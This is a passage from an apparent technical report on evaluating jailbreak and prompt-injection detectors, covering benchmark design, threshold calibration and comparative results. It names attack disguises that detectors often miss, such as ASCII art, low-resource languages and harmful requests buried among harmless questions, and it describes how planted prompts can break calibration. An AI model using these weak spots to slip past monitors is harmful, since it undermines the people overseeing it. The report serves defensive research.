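| Protective questions about crime or weapons | LLM auditor, guard model | The subject resembles that of harmful requests |

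Li and Liu's NotInject, for example, contains only sentences with trigger words. These sentences are fluent, so a perplexity filter would probably pass most of them, and the test would understate its FPR. A fair test needs all three kinds of text, with a separate FPR for each.

Perplexity matching makes benign texts resemble attacks on one measured property. For their benchmark, Alshaalan and Rodrigues sorted the perplexities of the fluent attacks into 70 bins on a logarithmic scale, then sampled benign prompts so that each bin held about the same share of both. Here is a simplified version with three bins and invented figures:

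| Perplexity | Attacks | Ordinary traffic | Matched benign set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Middle | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| High | 50% | 5% | 50% |

A filter that flags everything in the high bin catches half of the attacks. Its FPR is 5% on ordinary traffic but 50% on the matched set, where it does no better than random guessing.

Matching is a fair stress test when the question is whether a detector uses any evidence besides perplexity. It also suits a product whose users send text about as unusual as the attacks, such as code in many languages. It misstates how a filter would perform in a product with ordinary traffic, and the same goes for any other detector whose errors vary with perplexity. An evaluator who knows the product's traffic can correct for this:

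FPR in use = Σ (share of traffic in bin b) × (FPR measured in bin b)

Suppose a classifier flags 1%, 2% and 10% of benign texts in the low, middle and high bins. Its FPR is then 5.8% on the matched set and 1.6% on the ordinary traffic in the table. The correction assumes that the benign texts in each bin resemble the product's own texts in that bin. A set of encyclopaedia questions may not meet this condition for a coding assistant.

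Other test sets match different properties. NotInject puts the trigger words of attacks in benign texts, and BELLS-O puts the wrappers of attacks around them. Matching a property removes the advantage of detectors that rely on it. A test that combined perplexity matching, trigger words and wrappers would therefore handicap statistical filters and many trained classifiers while barely affecting auditors. To balance it, the evaluator should add harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones, and also run every detector on ordinary traffic.

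### Texts that a detector has already seen

Many public collections come with an official test split, but these splits give little protection against leakage. On the official splits of six collections, Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.997, practically the same as in ordinary cross-validation. Accuracy on the same six fell by between 1 and 25 percentage points when Fomin excluded the tested collection from training. Using only collections that contain both attacks and benign texts doesn't solve the problem, because accuracy on those still dropped by 12.5 points.

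Fomin also identifies the features responsible by retraining the classifier without each collection in turn and dividing each feature's new weight by its original weight. The smallest of these ratios is the feature's retention. If a weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when one collection is missing, retention is 0.15, and the feature probably reflects that collection more than attacks in general. Across the models, 28% to 44% of the most influential features depended on particular collections in this way.

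Overlap can also arise when one collection includes prompts from another. The detector in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) was trained on a public set called Jailbreak Classification and tested on 100 jailbreaks from In-the-Wild Jailbreak Prompts, which is also the source of the training set's jailbreaks. The paper describes the test prompts as distinct from the training data, but some could appear in both unless someone removed the shared prompts. Evaluators should trace each collection to its source and remove near-duplicates before splitting the data, and they should keep all variants of a request on the same side of the split. They should take the same care with detectors that compare inputs with stored examples. MTK's reference prompts include some from Dolly, a set of curated instructions, so Tehabsim and colleagues removed these before using Dolly as a benign test set.

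Developers of guard models and general models rarely publish a full list of their training texts, so an outside evaluator can't check directly whether those texts include the test prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to get round this by writing 145 new prompts and comparing models' accuracy on them with their accuracy on 1,300 public ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while that of one of IBM's guard models fell by only 6.5 points. Young suggests that some models had been trained on the public prompts.

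Part of Qwen3Guard's drop comes from the mix of benign prompts and attacks. About 500 of the public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the new ones, and a model that rarely flags anything will get most benign prompts right. But the mix can't explain most of the drop, because the reported figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught at least 85% of the public attacks and at most 36% of the new ones.

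A difference in style is a more serious rival explanation. More than half of the new attacks pose as academic research or business work, whereas most of the public ones are jailbreaks that circulated online. Qwen3Guard may have memorised the public attacks, or it may just be bad at detecting attacks framed as professional work. Rewording the public attacks while keeping their style and meaning would help to distinguish these explanations. If Qwen3Guard detected far fewer of the reworded attacks, that would suggest memorisation.

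### The BELLS-O fingerprint

Waibl and colleagues used rewording to deal with another form of leakage, in which the detector has never seen the test texts but is related to the model that wrote them. Their content-moderation set has 1,100 harmful requests, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 benign ones. In most categories, people wrote 30 of the harmful requests, an uncensored model based on a Mistral model generated 30, and 40 came from published collections. Two of the researchers approved every request.

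In the first run, Ministral 3B, a small general model from Mistral used as an auditor, scored about 97% and won by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues suspected that the test requests written by their Mistral-based generator carried a fingerprint, a statistical regularity in a model's writing that related models can detect. To remove it, they trained a paraphraser that was neither a Mistral model nor one of the detectors under test. They had the generator reword about 7,000 human-written prompts, then trained the paraphraser to turn the reworded versions back into the originals. Finally, they used the paraphraser to reword the 380 generated requests in the test set.

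Ministral's score fell about three points, to about 94%, and no other detector's score changed materially. These scores cover the whole set, but only about a third of the harmful requests had been paraphrased. Three points on 1,100 requests is 33 requests, so the drop on the paraphrased requests alone was probably around nine points.

The other scores stayed stable, which suggests that paraphrasing didn't make the requests harder in general. But this was one model in one early run, and the paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning, as when a question about hiding income in a tax haven became an open request for help with money laundering. In the released version, the generated requests are slightly easier than the others for 20 of 24 detectors, and models related to Mistral show no special advantage. Waibl and colleagues can't tell whether paraphrasing removed the fingerprint or only weakened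 it.

The same data may have another bias. Before people made the final choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 narrowed the generated requests in most categories from 60 to 40. It was also one of the detectors in the test, where it caught 77% of the generated harmful requests and 58% of the other harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the next largest gap, at 12 points. Waibl and colleagues say they can't rule out that the selection favoured requests that Claude models detect easily. Some of the gap may have another cause, because OpenAI's moderation model took no part in the selection and still had a gap of 10 points. The Singapore test may have a similar bias, because GPT-4o helped generate its attacks and two of the auditors ran on later GPT models.

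## Setting thresholds so that detectors can be compared

Even on a well-balanced test set, one detector can beat another just because it has a lower threshold. Lowering a threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign inputs. A fair comparison lets each detector flag the same share of benign inputs, then counts the attacks each one catches.

### The threshold formula

The tester chooses a target false-positive rate α, such as 1%, and a calibration set C of benign inputs that play no other part in the test. The threshold is a quantile of the scores on that set:

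τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x) : x in C }

With 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 1%, the tester sorts the scores from highest to lowest and sets τ to the eleventh, so that ten inputs score above it. Only the order of the scores matters, so the procedure works equally well for perplexities in the hundreds and probabilities between 0 and 1.

The tester then has to measure the FPR again on fresh benign inputs, because the threshold is guaranteed to meet its target only on the calibration set. Part of any difference between the two rates is due to chance. With 200 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, only ten scores lie above the threshold, and Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone could plausibly raise the actual FPR to about 9%.

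### What default settings compare

Many detectors come with a threshold of 0.5 or a fixed verdict, and neither corresponds to any particular FPR. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt-injection detectors, trained the same encoder five times, changing only the random seed, and gave each version the threshold with the best F1 on validation data. The five thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, although F1 on similar test data varied by only about 0.002. Most scores were probably close to 0 or 1, so thresholds in between gave nearly the same F1 and the best one was almost arbitrary. The five versions differed much more on hard benign inputs.

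Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, compared their own trained classifier with seven other models, first at default settings and then at thresholds that let each model flag at most 5% or 10% of safe requests. These are some of the results:

| Model | F1, default | Safe requests flagged, default | Harmful requests caught, 5% limit | Harmful requests caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
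| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5% | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 78.4% | 29.3% | 43.2% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 64.0% | 5.9% | 47.1% | 61.9% |

The two Qwen3Guard rows describe the same model. Strict mode counts the label "controversial" as harmful, which raises F1 by 14 points but makes it flag five times as many safe requests. At a matched FPR, strict mode does slightly worse than the other mode.

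DeepSeek, a general model given a written policy, nearly ties with Iris Content Guard at default settings but falls far behind at a 5% FPR limit. Ovalle and colleagues took its score from the probabilities of the words in its verdict. Models that reason before answering tend to give one verdict a probability close to 1, so their scores do little to separate confident mistakes from correct verdicts. Scoring the same model another way, such as by averaging several runs, might work better. DeepSeek also trails gpt-oss-safeguard by almost 20 points at 5% but leads it by 12 at 10%, so a ranking at one FPR may not hold at another.

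(The test favours the home side, since the developers of Iris Content Guard also built the benchmark. It also covers harmful content in general rather than attacks.)

The FPR at default settings varies even more among prompt injection detectors. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen of them on harmless tool outputs, the text that an AI agent receives from tools such as an email search. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of these outputs flagged ranged from 0% to 93%, depending on the detector. On a set of outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, PIGuard caught about three-quarters of the injections at 0.5 but flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. With the threshold set to give an FPR of 1%, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

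### How a good ranking can catch nothing

AUROC needs no threshold, but it can't replace a comparison at a fixed FPR, because two detectors can share an AUROC and still differ completely when few false positives are allowed. Here two invented detectors each score 100 benign inputs and ten attacks:

- Detector A gives all ten attacks nearly the same score. It is higher than the scores of 94 benign inputs and lower than those of the other six.
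- Detector B scores nine attacks above every benign input, and the tenth above only 40 of them.

A wins 10 × 94 = 940 of the 1,000 pairs of an attack and a benign input, and B wins 9 × 100 + 40 = 940. Both have an AUROC of 0.94, but they catch very different numbers of attacks:

| Benign inputs flagged | Attacks caught by A | Attacks caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 9 |
| 6 | 10 | 9 |

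At an FPR of 5% or below, A is useless. One more false positive makes it the better detector.

AUROC and TPR at a fixed FPR can move in opposite directions. Liu tested Sheltron, a small classifier for AI agents, with and without the user's request as extra input. Adding the request raised its AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its TPR at an FPR of 1% from 20.1% to 9.0%. An operator who needs few false positives and chose by AUROC would have picked the worse version.

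### Five detectors on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues did the most thorough study of thresholds for jailbreak detectors. They tested five detectors on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, against twelve jailbreak families. Four use a model's activations or gradients: MTK, GradSafe, a linear probe, and HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the activations. The fifth is windowed perplexity.

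They first set each threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 curated prompts from Dolly, then measured the FPR on real users' prompts from ToxicChat:

| Realised FPR on ToxicChat (target 5%) | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
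| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Nineteen of the 20 rates exceed the target, most by more than chance would explain. The cause is that Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts. The small calibration set doesn't explain the excess, because MTK's FPR was lower with an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, the difference in scores may be partly because other Dolly prompts served as their benign examples. But windowed perplexity uses no such examples and still had an FPR two to three times its target, so real users' prompts must also differ from curated ones in ways that affect detectors' scores.

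A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better. On Llama-2, the same MTK detector caught 96.5% of attacks on average with a threshold set on Dolly and 57.0% with one set on ToxicChat.

A calibration set can also be too hard. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested an off-the-shelf detector, LLM Guard, on benign prompts full of attack-like language. With its threshold set to flag no more than 5% of those prompts, LLM Guard caught 0.3% of the attacks. An operator whose users rarely write such prompts should not use them to set a threshold. Operators should set the threshold on ordinary traffic, then measure how many hard benign inputs the detector flags at that threshold.

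With thresholds set on real users' prompts, MTK's results depended heavily on the attack family. On Llama-2, it had an AUROC of 0.942 against the SAA suffixes, but its TPR was only 11.4%, at a realised FPR of 5.4%. At an FPR of 7.6%, it caught every SAA prompt. Much as with detector A, nearly all the attacks scored just below the highest-scoring benign prompts. The benign test set had 500 prompts, so the two FPRs differ by only 11 flagged prompts, and a different calibration sample could have produced almost any TPR.

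On Llama-3, by contrast, MTK's failure on SAA was stable. HiddenDetect also failed on SAA, but for a different reason. Its AUROC was 0.090, which means it usually ranked the attacks below benign prompts, and changing the threshold cannot correct that ranking.

Other families have the same problem. At the 5% target, 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20%. Apart from SAA, this happened most often with requests translated into Zulu.

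At a target of 1%, all of the internal detectors missed most attacks. Here are the results for Llama-3, averaged over the twelve families except in the last column:

| Detector | AUROC | TPR, 5% target | TPR, 1% target | TPR on SAA, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
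| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% | 100% |

MTK has the best AUROC and the best TPR at 5% FPR, but at 1% FPR the linear probe catches more than twice as many attacks, and its average TPR of 41.6% is the highest that any internal detector reached on any of the four models. Windowed perplexity almost equals MTK at 1% FPR, although its AUROC is close to chance. It caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, but its averages on those models imply a TPR of only 4% to 10% over the other eleven attack families. A detector with a poor average can therefore still be worth combining with others.

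These figures shouldn't be used to decide which design is best. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against reading them as a ranking, and they had to adapt GradSafe for three of the four models and HiddenDetect for all four. The protected models are also old and small by late 2026 standards.

### Reference data as a hidden setting

A threshold isn't the only setting that can decide a comparison. MTK's reference prompts matter too, and the swap that made it catch SAA on Llama-3 had different effects on other models. Tehabsim and colleagues also ran a control in which the replacements were ordinary malicious prompts. They reset the threshold each time and averaged over three reference sets:

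| Model | SAA caught: original | SAA caught: control | SAA caught: SAA-shaped | Other families: original | Other families: control | Other families: SAA-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

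On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the change improved detection of SAA but lowered detection of the other families by about six or seven points. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell no more than it did in the control. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell slightly and detection of everything else fell drastically.

Results can also depend on the random choice of reference examples. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100% when only the reference set changed. MTK's published code fixes one random seed for each model. Among about 50 seeds, the chosen one ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth, so the released configuration is likely to give better results than a typical run. Testers should report results from several draws for any detector that compares inputs with stored examples.

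### Detectors that give only a verdict

Some detectors return only "safe" or "unsafe" and have no adjustable threshold. The tester can measure such a detector's FPR and set the other detectors' thresholds to match it. For example, if that detector flags 24 of 1,000 benign calibration inputs, the tester sets the other thresholds so that each detector also flags 24, then compares all the detectors' TPRs on the same attacks.

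Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, compare their detector with each rival by resetting its threshold to match the rival's published FPR on a dataset. They choose the threshold on the same texts they use for scoring, which they admit slightly favours their detector. This bias can be small. When Ovalle and colleagues chose thresholds on separate data, no model's detection rate at the 5% limit changed by more than 1.2 points. A bigger weakness is that the commercial detector Lakera Guard has no published FPR for three of the datasets, so Goehausen and Sousa assumed 1%. If the true rate was lower, the comparison is unfair to Lakera Guard. Running every detector on the same benign inputs avoids the need to assume an FPR.

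Many detectors that seem to give only a verdict have a usable score underneath. The *PIDS-Bench* team left Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 out of their AUROC comparison for lack of a continuous score. Yet Liu set a threshold for Prompt Guard 2 at an FPR of 1%, and Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *TopoGuard*, a study of attacks on systems that retrieve documents, computed scores for another version of Llama Guard 3 from the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". For a general model that answers "Yes" or "No", Liu used:

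s = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)]

This requires access to the model's token probabilities. Without them, the tester may have only a few possible scores, as with the Singapore auditor's six levels, and many inputs will tie. If 12 of 1,000 benign inputs get the top score of 1.0 and another 30 get 0.8, the detector can run at an FPR of 1.2% or 4.2%, but not at 2%.

The tester can either report only the attainable points and set the other detectors to match them, or break ties at random. To reach a 2% false positive rate by breaking ties, the tester flags every input that scores 1.0 and a random 8 in 30 of those that score 0.8. If 60% of attacks score 1.0 and another 25% score 0.8, the expected TPR is 60% + (8/30) × 25%, or about 67%. Random tie-breaking is fine for a comparison but awkward in a product, because the same message could pass one day and fail the next.

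Ovalle and colleagues flag tied inputs either all together or not at all, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the share of safe inputs flagged within the limit. This rule is simple, but it can stop a detector from flagging anything. With a 5% limit, for example, that would happen if 6% of safe inputs tied at the top score.

### How many alarms are real

The right FPR depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is an attack and that a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and the detector catches 90. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 benign inputs, which is 999. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real. In general, with π as the share of inputs that are attacks:

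precision = TPR × π / [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)]

Catching every attack would raise precision only to 9%, while cutting the FPR to 0.1% at the same TPR would raise it to 47%. When attacks are rare, the FPR matters far more than the TPR to whoever reads the alarms.

Published precision figures can mislead if the assumed share of attacks is too high. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for spotting AI agents that misbehave, reports a judge with a TPR of 95.4% and an FPR of 5.6%. Misbehaviour makes up 8.1% of its test set, which the paper describes as a realistic base rate, so about 60% of the judge's alarms are real. If only 1 case in 1,000 were misbehaviour, fewer than 2% of the same judge's alarms would be real.

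A small FPR can also block many tasks when a detector checks many texts per task. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of the task's harmless tool outputs. An early ProtectAI detector flagged 3.5% of AgentDojo's outputs but would have blocked 12.4% of the tasks. If an agent read 50 outputs per task and the errors were independent, an FPR of 1% would block about 40% of tasks.

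*Confidently Wrong* (2026) explains why the usual check fails when a detector's score is read directly as the chance that an input is an attack, without a threshold. The check compares scores with outcomes over all inputs together, so benign inputs dominate the result. If 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that gives every input a score of 0.001 passes perfectly, even though it gives each attack a 99.9% chance of being harmless.

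### Calibrating without attacks

The threshold formula uses no attacks, so it suits operators who have plenty of benign traffic but few or no labelled attacks. Dahal and Xiong tested this approach on TopoGuard, a set of detectors that look for unrelated clusters among the sentences retrieved for a question. They set one threshold at the 99th percentile of benign scores and another using labelled attacks. Across four detectors and two datasets, the resulting TPRs differed by at most 0.07 percentage points. This is expected, since both methods aimed at the same FPR, which depends only on benign scores.

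Calibrating on benign inputs controls false positives but does not show how many attacks the detector misses. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a method for stopping conversations before a jailbreak succeeds, offers a guarantee on misses, but it needs a calibration set of malicious conversations with the successful turns marked. The guarantee assumes that new attacks resemble those in the set, so it can fail on a new attack family. A detector that stops every conversation at the start would also meet the guarantee, so evaluators still need to measure the FPR.

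A benign calibration set goes out of date when the system around the detector changes. Dahal and Xiong set thresholds for an FPR of 1% on contexts of six sentences, and the FPR rose to between 5.2% and 6.5% when they supplied ten. The opposite change, from ten sentences to six, lowered the FPR to 0.1%, which would probably have reduced the number of detections too. They recommend recalibrating after any change to the retrieval system, including the model that turns text into vectors.

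### When the underlying model changes

Updating the protected model can have the same effect on a detector that reads its activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on one version of a model, set their thresholds for an FPR of 1%, and ran the unchanged probes on the next version. They tested 18 cases from 16 public updates.

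In the worst case, when Mistral-7B changed from a base model to an instruction-following one, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. An update can shift all the scores together, which doesn't change AUROC because it depends only on their order. If every score rises by 2, each benign input that used to score less than 2 below the threshold becomes a false positive.

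Scores can also shift down, which is more dangerous because missing alarms tend to go unnoticed. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's TPR fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost the same AUROC.

The FPR at least doubled in eight of the first nine cases, most of which turned a base model into an instruction-following one. The other nine were mainly updates to models that already followed instructions, which is closer to what an operator would face. In that group, the FPR at least doubled in two cases and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference. With a looser threshold, set for a 5% FPR, the rate at least doubled or fell by more than half in 6 of the 18 cases, compared with 11 at 1%.

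Operators can detect a change in the false positive rate (FPR) by keeping their benign calibration prompts and counting how many score above the old threshold after an update. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer, this method detected 93.6% of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC detected 1.9%. The counting method correctly flagged no such change in 88.6% of the other cases.

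Resetting the threshold on the stored prompts brought the FPR back to within 2% of its target in all of the first nine cases (between 0.98% and 1.02%, on average). But the reset doesn't always restore the TPR, which in the worst case above was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

Shire and Kim tested only linear probes, but any detector that computes its score from the protected model, such as MTK, GradSafe or the change-point filter, could drift in the same way. A separate encoder such as Prompt Guard keeps the same scores when the protected model changes. An LLM auditor's scores can change when its own model is updated, and if that model is hosted, the provider may update it on its own schedule.

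The stored prompts need protection. At a 1% target with 1,000 prompts, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into the set, the new threshold rose above every benign prompt's score, and the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

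## What side-by-side tests have found

Most papers about detectors compare a new method only with similar ones. BELLS-O is the largest test in this report that compares different kinds of detector, running trained detectors and general models on the same prompts. A smaller study of product recommendations also includes a perplexity filter. A third paper tests a perplexity filter on several jailbreak templates, and the filter does very well on some and very poorly on others.

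### Jailbreaks in BELLS-O

Waibl and colleagues tested 19 of their 33 detectors on attacks. Five were trained specifically to detect attacks: Lakera Guard, PIGuard, LLM Guard and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. The other 14 are general models used as auditors, all given the same short instruction to answer 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. The jailbreak test has 19,049 prompts from four collections: the team's own wrapped requests, the BET combinations, and the public sets WildJailbreak and In-the-Wild Jailbreak Prompts. The injection test has 2,228 prompts from two public sets.

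Here are the results for the five trained detectors and half of the general models. Each collection counts equally in the averages.

| Detector | Jailbreaks flagged | Benign flagged, jailbreak test | Injections flagged | Benign flagged, injection test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| LLM Guard | 63.4% | 50.4% | 62.9% | 0.5% |
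| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 52.2% | 31.0% | 58.1% | 0.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 43.7% | 26.3% | 55.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 66.2% | 2.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 14.7% | 69.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 53.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.5% | 7.6% | 46.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 46.3% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68.2% | 6.1% | 53.2% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.5% | 7.8% | 33.6% | 0.1% |

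On the jailbreak test, the median trained detector flagged 50.4% of benign prompts, while the median general model flagged 14.2%. Lakera Guard caught the most attacks, but only because it flagged nearly every prompt.

The detectors ran at different false-positive rates, but different thresholds can't explain most of the gap between them. GPT-5.2 caught more jailbreaks than PIGuard and flagged far fewer benign prompts. Raising PIGuard's threshold would have reduced its false positives but couldn't have increased the number of jailbreaks it caught. The same argument applies to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard 2. Lakera Guard might have kept much of its detection rate at a higher threshold, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

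The labels matter more, because BELLS-O counts harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers as benign. PIGuard flagged 58.5% of these prompts but only 0.3% of the benign prompts in the injection test. An operator whose users rarely write jailbreak-style prompts would see a false positive rate far below 58.5%.

The ranking reverses on one of the four collections, In-the-Wild, which consists of jailbreaks that people shared online. The median trained detector caught 92% of them and the median general model 73%. Such jailbreaks have circulated for years, so the trained detectors have probably learned from similar ones, or even the same ones. The general models also had to judge harm, and a jailbreak template can be an obvious attempt to remove a model's restrictions without asking for anything harmful. Waibl and colleagues did not measure false positives on this collection, so the trained detectors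 may have caught more jailbreaks there at the expense of flagging more harmless inputs.

### Results by technique

The team's own collection puts the same requests into nine kinds of wrapper, and this shows where the two groups differ. The figures are medians for each group:

| Technique | General models: attacks flagged | General models: benign flagged | Trained detectors: attacks flagged | Trained detectors: benign flagged |
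|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding (ciphers, altered spelling) | 91.4% | 2.1% | 54.7% | 43.0% |
| Low-resource language | 80.2% | 0.0% | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| Request inside JSON, XML or similar | 96.2% | 43.5% | 89.4% | 82.0% |
| ASCII art | 10.1% | 0.5% | 43.1% | 44.0% |
| Sensitive words broken up | 91.0% | 0.5% | 38.4% | 51.0% |
| Nonsense suffix | 90.8% | 0.0% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Role-play, authority and other pressure | 85.9% | 16.8% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
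| Request after harmless questions | 91.7% | 0.5% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Request among harmless questions | 89.4% | 1.0% | 6.5% | 5.0% |

Each row is based on about 620 harmful and 100 benign prompts, so each detector's detection rate has a margin of error of up to about 4 percentage points, and its false-positive rate has one of up to about 10.

The trained detectors flagged harmful and harmless role-play at almost the same rate, which suggests that they respond much more to the wrapper than to the request inside. In the last two rows, the wrapper is a list of ordinary questions and answers with no jailbreak wording. PIGuard and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught fewer than 7% of these attacks. The general models had little trouble detecting them because the harmful request is still in plain words.

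The same reasoning explains the suffix row. BELLS-O appends ready-made nonsense to a readable request, and an auditor can ignore the nonsense. The result is weaker evidence about suffixes that an attacker has optimised, which might also disturb the auditor's judgement.

Seventeen of the 19 detectors caught less than half of the attacks written in ASCII art, which arranges characters into pictures of letters. The other two, LLM Guard and PIGuard, caught 100% and 90%, but they also flagged 100% and 88% of the harmless requests drawn the same way. The detectors seem to either miss the text in the picture or flag all ASCII art, whatever it spells.

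Some general models differed greatly from one another, which the group medians don't show. On encoded requests, GPT-5.2 caught 93.9% of the attacks and flagged none of the benign requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 99.5% of the attacks but flagged 91.9% of the benign requests, so it behaved much like a detector of encodings. GPT-5 mini caught only 29.0% of the attacks.

Combining disguises did not make attacks harder to catch, but it did raise false positives. In the BET collection, the median general model caught 85.3% of attacks with one disguise and 88.5% of those with three or more, while its false-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 23.2%. For trained detectors, detection rose from 58.9% to 78.8% and false positives from 51.7% to 76.6%. These figures are only a rough guide because the BET prompts are built from so few distinct requests.

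Waibl and colleagues also compared six pairs of related general models and concluded that newer or larger models mostly flag fewer benign prompts without catching more attacks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 25.6% of benign prompts and Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4%, while their detection rates differed by about one percentage point. But in three pairs, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, detection fell along with the false-positive rate. A stricter internal standard for calling a prompt harmful would also lower both rates, so those pairs aren't clear evidence of better judgement. The larger gpt-oss model was an exception, catching 88.2% of jailbreaks while the smaller one caught 67.3%.

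### Is training the problem?

The five trained detectors in BELLS-O's jailbreak test all look for signs of an attack, whereas the general models had to look for harm. Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised system only on its main use, so they did not test Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard or the other guard models trained to recognise harmful content on jailbreaks. The results therefore don't establish that general models beat trained ones at detecting jailbreaks.

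Trained guard models and general models performed about equally on plain requests with no wrapper. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version, in strict mode, caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 benign ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3% of the benign requests. The difference in detection was not statistically significant, so guard training evidently does not prevent a model from recognising harm in plain text.

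Guard models may not recognise harmful content inside a jailbreak wrapper. In earlier tests, Llama Guard caught 28.9% of jailbreaks in Fomin's study, and the smallest Qwen3Guard caught 54% of the fluent attacks in the Singapore study. Running the guard models on the BELLS-O jailbreaks would separate the effect of training from the effect of being designed to detect the wrong thing.

BELLS-O also leaves out statistical filters, AI agents, real traffic, and attacks that are optimised against a particular target or spread over several turns. The jailbreak and injection results come from a single run. The trained detectors were generally much faster, which matters when choosing a detector but doesn't measure what it can catch.

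### Prompt injection in BELLS-O

Two trained detectors performed best on prompt injections. PIGuard caught 92.1% with almost no false positives, and Lakera Guard caught 95.6% but flagged 14.4% of benign prompts. No general model caught more than 69.2% of the injections.

The lead comes mostly from one of the two collections:

| Detector | deepset: attacks flagged | deepset: benign flagged | Malignant: attacks flagged | Malignant: benign flagged |
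|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 85.2% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 22.8% | 0.3% | 93.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.5% | 3.5% | 96.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.5% | 3.6% | 93.9% | 1.7% |

On Malignant, the better general models came close to PIGuard. On deepset, none of them caught more than half of the injections.

Part of the reason is that the general models had to answer a question about harm. In the test by Sultana and colleagues, a plain question about injections was enough to detect every one. But the choice of question can't fully explain the result, because Prompt Guard 2, which looks for attack techniques, did even worse on deepset than GPT-5.2.

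PIGuard may also have had an advantage, because its training data may have included some of the test prompts. It was trained on 20 public datasets, and both test sets are public.

### All three paradigms on product listings

Some online shops now recommend products using language models that read each product's title and description. A seller can reword a listing so that the model recommends it more often. Yang, Xu and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, a trained classifier and general models on these attacks in *GuardAgent* (2027).

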